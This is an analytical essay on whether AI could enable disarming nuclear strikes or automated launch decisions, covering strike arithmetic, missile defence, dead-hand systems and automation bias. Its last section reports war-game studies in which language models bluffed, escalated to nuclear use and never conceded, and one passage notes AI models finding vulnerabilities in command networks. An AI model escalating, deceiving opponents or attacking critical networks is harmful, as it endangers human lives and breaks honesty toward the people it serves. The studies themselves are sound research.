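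In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies discussed in this debate and found that only one, using AI to process passive sonar data, could improve detection. He calls that improvement evolutionary. This contradicts Pimpale's hopes for radar and lasers, and the two specialist studies are better evidence than Pimpale's essay, which relies on detection in favourable conditions. However, little is publicly known, and Horowitz (2026) called his own conclusions tentative for that reason in testimony to a US commission about China's undersea programmes, including one called Transparent Oceans.

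Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles, look easier for AI to find. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and software can learn what a launcher looks like from photographs of military parades. Even a rough location would help an attacker, who could fire several nuclear warheads into the area. Nets over roads, decoy trucks, tunnels, and driving at night or under cloud are all cheap countermeasures. In a war, the defender could also shoot at the satellites.

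Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep these launchers in their garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack could catch them there. But a government already at war would probably have sent its launchers into the countryside. A surprise strike is therefore more useful to a state starting a war than to one trying to end it.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

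Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, so that missing one launcher doesn't change the chance of destroying the others, the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
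| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still leave at least one intact almost two times in three. Firing a second warhead at every launcher makes up only for faults in the first, such as a failed engine. If each warhead has a 95% chance and such faults are the only cause of failure, the two together have a 99.75% chance, and the probability that no launcher survives rises from 0.6% to 78%. If the attacker has mistaken a decoy for a launcher, both warheads hit the decoy.

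That is an example of *correlated failure*, in which one cause produces many misses at once. If targeting software is right about every launcher 99% of the time, and the enemy fools it completely the other 1%, each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still one. But the chance of a perfect strike rises from 37% to 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases all 100 launchers survive. Correlation can therefore make complete success more likely, but it also makes failure much worse.

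A mixture of the two kinds of error is more realistic. Suppose the software gives the attacker a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, unless the enemy has built a kind of shelter that the software can't see into. If there is a 5% chance that such shelters exist, and they would hide 20 launchers, the chance of a perfect strike is 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%, and there is a 5% chance that at least 20 launchers survive. The attacker could estimate the 99.9% by testing the software on launchers whose positions it already knows, but it has no good way to estimate the 5%, because that depends on what the enemy has managed to hide.

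Nobody can rehearse the whole strike either. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who spoke alongside Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president who did believe it would still have to order hundreds of nuclear launches based on an untested prediction.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a strike needs to be. Many academics think a first strike that destroyed 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be useless, because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American policymakers have long favoured *damage limitation*, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view might risk an imperfect strike, or at least threaten one to make an enemy stop fighting. Submarines make such a strike riskier, because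 a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence could stop some of the missiles that the attacker's strike misses. If the strike has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher and interceptors stop 90% of the remaining missiles, each missile has a 0.5% chance of getting through. The chance that none of the 100 missiles gets through is 61%, compared with 0.6% without interceptors.

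The Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calculates how many interceptors the shield would need. The main difficulty is that a satellite in low orbit doesn't stay above its target, so most interceptors are out of reach at any moment.

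A simplified calculation for China's missile silos starts with how long the missiles burn, which is probably about 190 seconds. If the system takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, 160 seconds remain. An interceptor that travels at 4 km a second can cover 640 km in that time, so it can protect a circle of about 1.3 million square kilometres. The satellites' orbits have to span the band of the Earth between about 42 degrees north and 42 degrees south, which is 344 million square kilometres, so there must be roughly 270 interceptors in orbit for every one within reach. China's densest field has 110 silos, so one shot at each missile in a simultaneous launch would take nearly 30,000 interceptors.

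Stein and colleagues estimate that the shield would need several thousand interceptors under more optimistic assumptions, and well over 100,000 under less optimistic ones. About a fifth would need replacing every year as they fell out of orbit. If the other side used missiles that burn out in 100 seconds, each interceptor would reach only 280 km, and the constellation would have to be about five times as large. Russia or China could also launch cheap unarmed rockets to use up interceptors, or shoot the satellites down. Faster software would help the shield a little. But if the system released interceptors after 15 seconds, there would be almost no time for anyone to decide, and it might attack a peaceful space launch.

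Pimpale accepts that such a shield has been too expensive and argues that AI will change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

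That looks optimistic given his own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for between about half and 70% of spending, and production accounts for the rest. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make production much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, because most of the price of many components covers design and testing, but he has no example of this happening for a whole rocket or satellite.

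### Disabling command networks

If a government's orders don't reach its missile crews, it may not matter how many missiles survive. Bombs alone are unlikely to cut off those orders. American nuclear command runs through more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, though he expects it to be more useful for giving other attacks time to work than for deciding the war by itself.

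Evaluations in 2026 showed that AI models can find software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a system. Pimpale gives the example of Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. He thinks it unlikely that an attacker could simply take over a nuclear warning system this way, and more likely that an attacker could confuse or delay the system, or make its owner trust it less.

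This is evidence about part of Case C, in which an AI system disables a country's power and command networks. Finding a flaw is an early step in that attack. The system would then have to get into networks that may be cut off from the internet, stay there undetected, shut down enough of them at the same moment, and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. A high score on a single network is weak evidence that a system could do all this at once. If an AI system had a 90% chance of disabling any one network and needed to disable ten independent ones, it would disable all ten only about 35% of the time.

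An attacker also can't test its software on the enemy's command network, because an intrusion there could look like the start of a nuclear strike. It would have to practise on a copy, which would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The defender can run the same AI tools on its real network to find flaws. These obstacles don't make Case C impossible, and better models will presumably make the early steps easier. But no evaluation can measure whether a government would stop fighting after losing its power grid.

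Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for their commanders if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

### Mass autonomous forces

The drone swarm in Case B is an attempt to gain the smaller kind of advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues include next-generation drones among the weapons that could overwhelm an opponent without affecting its nuclear deterrent. A large enough swarm might well defeat a country with no drone industry and no allies to supply it.

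A better-equipped enemy can spread out its troops, hide its vehicles and send up interceptor drones. Lindsay notes that armies have long responded to deadlier weapons by dispersing, which makes fighting harder to coordinate. He expects AI to add to that difficulty for the attacker too, and to make human judgement more important.

If the enemy has nuclear weapons, destroying its army could be the most dangerous moment of the war. Its government would have lost its other means of defence but would still have its missiles. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have not been able to make it give up anything it considers vital.

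### Attacking before the weapon is ready

Most of these countermeasures take months or years to put in place, so Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. During parts of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became good at tracking them. A new advantage of that kind might be hard to notice. Other states would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit, but not improvements in the software a state uses to read satellite images it already has.

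A government that fears falling behind has a reason to attack early. This is the commitment problem described earlier, with the added worry that the rival's lead might become permanent. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that its rival will soon have a decisive weapon, and it values preventing this at 100. It also thinks an attack on the rival's AI project would work half the time. The attack is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so the government will attack if it expects the resulting harm to itself to be less than 10. It may do so even if the weapon doesn't exist or isn't possible. Mitre therefore warns that what states believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. The United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme.

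Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Each state would refrain from seeking AI dominance because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The responses they describe escalate from spying and covert tampering to open cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They argue that this deterrence already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and almost impossible to protect from missiles.

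The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, and a missile attack is fairly easy to recognise. Under MAIM, a state must act before the danger arrives, based on its own guess about what a rival is training. If it waits, it may act too late, because, as Pimpale observes, sabotage does little good once the rival has trained a sufficiently capable system. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether this ambiguous period before AGI is the time of greatest risk.

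*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but warns that sabotage could cause *escalation*, an increase in the intensity or scope of the conflict. If AI projects became hard to hack, the only threat left would be to bomb them, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. The paper also predicts that sabotage would only slow AI progress, not stop it permanently.

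MAIM is a plan for states at peace. Once two countries are at war, each is probably already attacking the other's computers, so the threat of sabotage would deter little. The losing side might also see its AI project as its last chance. Pimpale expects the fear of a disarming strike to make nuclear states give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching their missiles at the first warning of an attack, even if nobody ever builds the weapons for such a strike.

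## Why a state might let a machine decide: speed and commitment

The better-known reason for letting a machine decide is speed. A government may have only minutes to use its missiles before it loses them, and may not want to spend that time finding the president. The other reason is that an enemy may doubt that any person would carry out a terrible threat, but believe that a machine would. These reasons favour different designs, because a machine meant to make a threat believable has to be public, while a fast one is useful even if the enemy doesn't know about it.

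### Choices a state could hand over

A person or a machine has to decide whether to attack, what to hit, when to start and when to stop. A state can delegate any of these decisions and keep the others.

| Choice left to the machine | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Where and when to attack | The drone at Zaporizhzhia, whose software chose the aim point |
| Timing | What to attack, and that an attack will happen | Software that fires approved missiles once a launcher stops moving |
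| Whether to strike | The conditions for a strike, in advance | Case D |
| When to stop | When to start | Case B, after people release the swarm |

People who delegate the choice of whether to strike still write a rule in advance, but some rules leave much more for the machine to decide than others. An officer who sets a ship's gun to fire at any incoming missile can predict almost exactly when it will fire. The leaders in Case D can't predict the launch this way, because it depends on a forecast that the machine has not yet made.

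The choice of when to stop gets less attention, but it matters to a state that wants to compel a surrender, because a government has little reason to surrender if it expects the swarm in Case B to go on killing its soldiers. The swarm would have to recognise a surrender, even by a single battalion that has lost contact with its headquarters.

A state could also let a machine stop an attack but not start one. A drone that breaks off when it detects children near its target will sometimes waste a flight, but it can't attack anything a person hasn't approved.

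### How approval becomes a formality

A state can also delegate the decision by accident if the officers in Case A accept whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice *automation bias*. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

People can die when a crew trusts a machine too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot missile system killed three people. The system's software failed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and its crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress,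 rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

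Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After adjustment for other factors, the rate after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, because people who know a little about AI may not know enough to see its limits. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had got only about half of the practice rounds right, no better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

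Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both figures include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

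The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this made little difference to the comparison group. Both groups left their answer unchanged after correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the totals suggest that the 45% includes trials where the person's first answer already agreed with the advice.

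The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep officers in the loop. Suppose 1% of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign had been software mistakes. Officers who accepted every proposal would have approved all 130, while officers who did as well as the cadets would have approved about 11. But the cadets were volunteers judging one picture at a time with no lives at stake. An officer in a war may face hundreds of proposals a day, and the evidence behind each can take far longer to check than the shape of a wing.

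More accurate software can make human review less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. The officer could be given fewer proposals and more time to check each, although a commander who bought the software for its speed may not want that. Some people might instead conclude that the officer should be removed, since the approval has become a formality.

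### The speed argument

The argument for delegating a strike because of its urgency has three premises:

1. A chance to end the war may last only minutes.
2. People are too slow to notice it, discuss it and give the order in that time.
3. A machine can recognise the chance reliably and act on it.

If all three are true, a state that waits for a human decision will miss its chance to end the war, and the delay will cause the deaths in the months of fighting that follow. This is a serious moral reason to let a machine decide, and slow decisions do sometimes lead to deaths.

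The first premise is true of many military targets, such as a missile launcher that is about to move. It is much less clear that a whole war can depend on a few minutes. The United States and Israel took a brief opportunity to kill Iran's supreme leader, which was about as valuable as any an attacker could hope for, yet the war went on for months. Killing leaders can even prolong a war if it removes the people who could have ordered a surrender.

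The same campaign is also evidence against the second premise. American forces hit thousands of targets that appeared only after take-off, and Central Command said there was human verification. A government can save more time by approving an attack on a particular launcher in advance and leaving only the moment of firing to the software.

People are most likely to be too slow when nuclear missiles are already on their way. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need to automate its response. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles later cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact.

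Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the American forces. They also described three alternatives. The United States could build mobile missiles that would survive a first strike, adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, or place its own weapons close enough to its rivals to push them into arms control talks. They wrote that they cared more about getting the country to deal with the shrinking decision time than about which solution it chose. Luke O'Brien replied the following month, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

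The proposal makes sense only if a president who waits will lose the ability to retaliate. But American missile submarines are so hard to find that many would survive a surprise attack and could fire hours or days later. The greater risk is that an attack kills the president or destroys the communications network. A president can prepare for this without a machine by authorising officers to launch in some circumstances, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did.

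Lowther and McGiffin were also trying to deter an attack, not end a war. A state under attack has to respond on its enemy's timetable, but one planning a strike to end a war can often choose when to act. If it misses one chance, it may get another, but it can't undo a mistaken nuclear launch.

### How often the machine would be right

The third premise can fail even if the software does very well in tests. Suppose a real chance to end the war occurs on 1 day in 1,000. The machine detects 99% of real chances, but it also reports a chance on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it would report 99 of the 100 real chances, plus 999 false ones on the other 99,900 days. Only 99 of its 1,098 signals, or about 9%, would be real.

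The accuracy figure is misleading because ordinary days are far more common than the days the machine is meant to detect. The table shows how rare false signals would have to become if nothing else changed.

| False signals on ordinary days | Share of all signals that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Nobody could confirm the lower rates from experience. To be about 95% confident that false signals occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, engineers would need roughly 30,000 ordinary days, or 82 years, without one. They could simulate any number of days of crisis, but the error rate they measured would apply to a real war only if the simulation resembled it. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war that way.

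An enemy that learns which signs the machine detects can also fake them. If the software treats silent radios and abandoned checkpoints as signs of collapse, the enemy can turn off its radios and empty its checkpoints to draw an attack onto decoys.

Whether a 9% chance is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting on a false signal wastes one missile on an empty field and acting on a real one could end the war, a commander might reasonably fire every time. At these odds, the benefit of striking on a real signal has to be about ten times the harm of striking on a false one, and a nuclear strike is very unlikely to meet that condition.

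A person can raise the share of accepted signals that are real by checking each one against other evidence. Suppose an officer rejects 90% of false signals and wrongly rejects 10% of real ones. Of the original 1,098 signals, 89 real and 100 false ones would remain, so the share of real ones would rise from 9% to 47%. If the officer approves everything, it stays at 9%. The improvement also depends on the officer knowing something the software doesn't already take into account.

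### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov had that kind of knowledge during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. His job was to pass on the system's warnings, but he knew that the United States was very unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Petrov's superiors might have been less sceptical. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by 1983, headed the KGB, its security service, in 1981. In a previously secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), he described the KGB's main objective from 1981 as not missing preparations for a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that the leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported the alarm as real.

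The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators selected data that tended to support their belief that the United States was aggressive, which biased its estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz write that this contributed to the scare later in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their nuclear readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. If people who expect an attack choose the data, a program's estimate can reflect their fears while appearing to be independent.

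Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can catch an error the designers didn't foresee. People often cite it as proof that a person must stay in the loop, but it is one case, and another officer might have followed procedure and reported an attack. Engineers could also have programmed the system to ignore small numbers of missiles, but they would have had to think of that before the false alarm, and an enemy who discovered the rule could have started with a small attack.

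### The commitment argument

Speed doesn't matter if the aim is to make the enemy give in before any strike, but a machine could still help because, unlike human leaders, it will not hesitate over the consequences of carrying out a threat unless someone programs it to. In a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when his staff asked him to push a launch button, and he wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. This account comes from a Soviet general who was there, whose recollections appear in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

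Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a machine is meant to work the same way.

Suppose an opponent would lose 40 by yielding and 100 if struck. If it thinks a human leader would carry out the threat with probability 0.2, its expected loss from resisting is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 40, so it resists. If it thinks a machine would strike with probability 0.95, its expected loss from resisting is 95, so it yields. This is the most attractive version of the argument, because the machine ends the war without firing.

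To have this effect, the device must meet three conditions:

- The opponent must know about it. A secret machine leaves the opponent's estimate at 0.2.
- The opponent must believe that it works and is switched on. A government could announce a machine it has not built, and the opponent knows this.
- The owner must find it hard to switch off. Otherwise the opponent can expect the owner to lose its nerve and stop the launch, and the threat is again only as strong as the owner's will.

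An opponent may yield even if it doubts that the machine is on. If it thinks there is a chance b that the machine is on, and otherwise expects a human to decide, it puts the probability of a strike at 0.95b + 0.2(1 − b). In this example, it would yield if b were more than about 27%, because that probability would then exceed 0.4. A state that demands more has to make its opponent more confident that the machine is on. If yielding meant a loss of 70 instead of 40, b would have to be more than about 67%.

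A state would struggle to prove that its system has no off switch. An inspector might read the launch software and find no way to cancel a launch, but the owner could add one the next day. The inspection would also help the opponent find weaknesses in the system. Four nuclear powers, the United States, Britain, France and China, have made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command, and they would have to abandon these publicly before an opponent could believe such a threat.

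Each condition also makes an error more dangerous. Once other governments know what triggers the machine, one of them, or a group of hackers, could set it off on purpose. An opponent who believes the machine will carry out its threat will take a false sign of an imminent launch seriously and may fire first. And if the owner can't easily switch the machine off, nobody can correct a mistake. If the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10,000 each day, it is about 0.3% over a month and 3.6% over a year. A person who could stop nine mistaken launches out of ten would reduce both figures to about a tenth, but would also weaken the threat.

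False launches also weaken the opponent's reason to yield, because the opponent might yield and be struck anyway. In the example, yielding is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a strike by more than 40 percentage points. A machine that strikes 95% of the time when the opponent resists and 60% of the time when the opponent yields is frightening, but it gives the opponent no reason to yield, because yielding lowers the probability by only 35 points.

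This is a problem for Case D in particular. With a tripwire, such as a launch that follows automatically if an army crosses a certain river, the opponent knows exactly what to avoid. If a machine instead launches when it forecasts that doing so would mean fewer deaths, the opponent can't see the forecast and may not know how to change it. The commitment argument therefore favours a simple, predictable device. A machine chosen for its ability to interpret a complicated war is much less predictable, and so much less useful as a threat.

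The owner takes a large risk as well. Suppose it would gain 40 if the opponent yielded and lose 200 to nuclear retaliation if the machine struck. If the opponent resists, the owner's expected loss is 0.95 × 200 = 190. The threat is therefore better than making none only if the owner is more than 83% sure that the opponent will yield. An opponent might resist even if it believes the machine would strike, because it has lost control of its troops or misunderstood which actions would trigger a strike.

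### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet engineers built something close to such a device in the 1980s, but the government kept it secret. The system, called Perimeter and also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders before they could give an order. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, interviewed scientists who helped develop it. According to The Independent's report of his findings, the Soviet Union tested it on November 13, 1984, by launching a communications rocket and then firing an SS-18 missile by remote control. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Perimeter came into service in 1985 and has been an open secret since 1993.

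Most accounts agree on how the system worked. Officials had to turn it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found signs of one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that flew across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles, as Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* describes.

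In Blair's account, the sensors activated the command rockets automatically. But ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which draws on later interviews with one of the system's builders, explains that Perimeter was not fully automatic. A 2009 post on the political blog Daily Kos adds that Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers, then dropped it because they thought it too risky. If ABC News and Daily Kos are right, Soviet planners delegated very little to the machine, because it controlled when the officers received the authority to launch but left the decision to launch to them.

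Requiring several signs of an attack made a false alarm less likely, but one accident could have produced more than one of them. An explosion at a Soviet nuclear base, for example, might have triggered the sensors and cut the lines to Moscow. The officers would then have had to work out what had happened, possibly with no one to ask.

Perimeter could not frighten the Americans while they didn't know about it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). In an extract quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson writes that the Soviets kept the system secret because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it, and because they had also built it to deter themselves.

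The second explanation, unlike the speed argument, is that the system gives leaders more time to decide. A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles and fears losing the power to retaliate has a strong reason to launch at once, but one who knows that retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed can wait to find out whether the warning is real. Another of the system's developers told Thompson that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads", in a passage that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces. These recollections come from people with an interest in presenting their work as a safeguard, but the reasoning is sound and holds even if the enemy doesn't know about the system.

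Perimeter may still exist. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said it had been improved and was working. They wanted the American system to go further by assessing an incoming attack itself and selecting a response, instead of waiting for evidence that the leaders were dead.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

No state has publicly used an automated nuclear weapon to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first scenario they read, Vladimir Putin warned NATO in vague terms not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Russia's leaders kept control of the launch in some versions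 of this threat, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and whether Britain should cross it. The table compares the automated threat with the equally explicit threat that left humans in control.

| Experiment | Participants | Perceived chance of a nuclear strike | Support for crossing Putin's line |
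|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No statistically clear difference |
| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament (MPs) | No statistically clear difference | About 9 percentage points lower |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human one. The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because one sentence stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments.

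The MPs' answers fit the commitment argument less well. They gave nearly the same chance of a nuclear strike for the human threat (38.5%) and the automated one (39.1%), but were still less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. If automation works by making a strike more likely, their estimate should have been higher for the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for the machine, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from one. The 9-point difference also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, each of whom read both versions.

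Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect. In the first experiment, 35% of people thought a nuclear strike was likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A state that wants its nuclear threats taken seriously can therefore get part of the benefit by stating them clearly, without giving a machine any authority.

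Automation also made members of the public in the first experiment more afraid of an accident. Their estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line, was more than 13 percentage points higher with automation. Their estimate of the chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line rose by about as much, so they thought obeying the threat would lower the risk by no more than before. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could still help Russia, because it might make people want to end the crisis.

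Participants in all three experiments read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to judge this for itself, probably from incomplete intelligence and in the middle of a war. The fictional threat was also meant to keep other countries out of a war, which is usually easier than making a country already fighting give up. Explicit threats also worked against Russia by increasing public support for higher military spending and reducing public support for nuclear disarmament.

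## How AI models decide in simulated wars

Since 2024, researchers have put *large language models* in charge of countries in simulated crises. The results give some evidence of how a machine like the one in Case D might decide. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of text. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran one of the experiments, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He added that the models already advise human strategists and will probably do so more.

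### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, one at a time, by having each play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, which ranged from opening peace talks to launching a nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused this design, reports that all five models in the original study escalated the crisis, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and none calmed it down over the 14 days. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five not trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer.

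In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues asked language models and national security experts to respond to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the researchers altered the scenario.

Later researchers tested newer models, let them build reputations over many turns, and asked them the same question repeatedly. Their results are less uniform. Some models held back for dozens of turns. One model almost never recommended a nuclear strike in one experiment but recommended one in nearly every run of another.

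### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

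On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

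Payne reports *tactical* nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and threats of *strategic* nuclear attack on cities in 76%. In the one game without tactical nuclear use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

The 95% figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon, because it counts every action that scored 450 or more, including two threats to destroy cities that a model could make without launching anything. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for signalling and threats.

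All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports said the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents raised a lesser attack or threat to the top of the scale. The table gives each model's results over its 14 games. The last two columns leave out games in which a model played itself.

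| Model | Games at 450 or above | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Once, by choice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Twice, by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

### No concessions

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of their moves.

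The rules of Payne's game explain part of this. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so there is no bargaining range, and a model that concedes while its opponent attacks only falls further behind. The number of people killed also doesn't count toward the score. A system built to end a war with as few deaths as possible would have a different goal, and these games can't show how well a model would pursue it.

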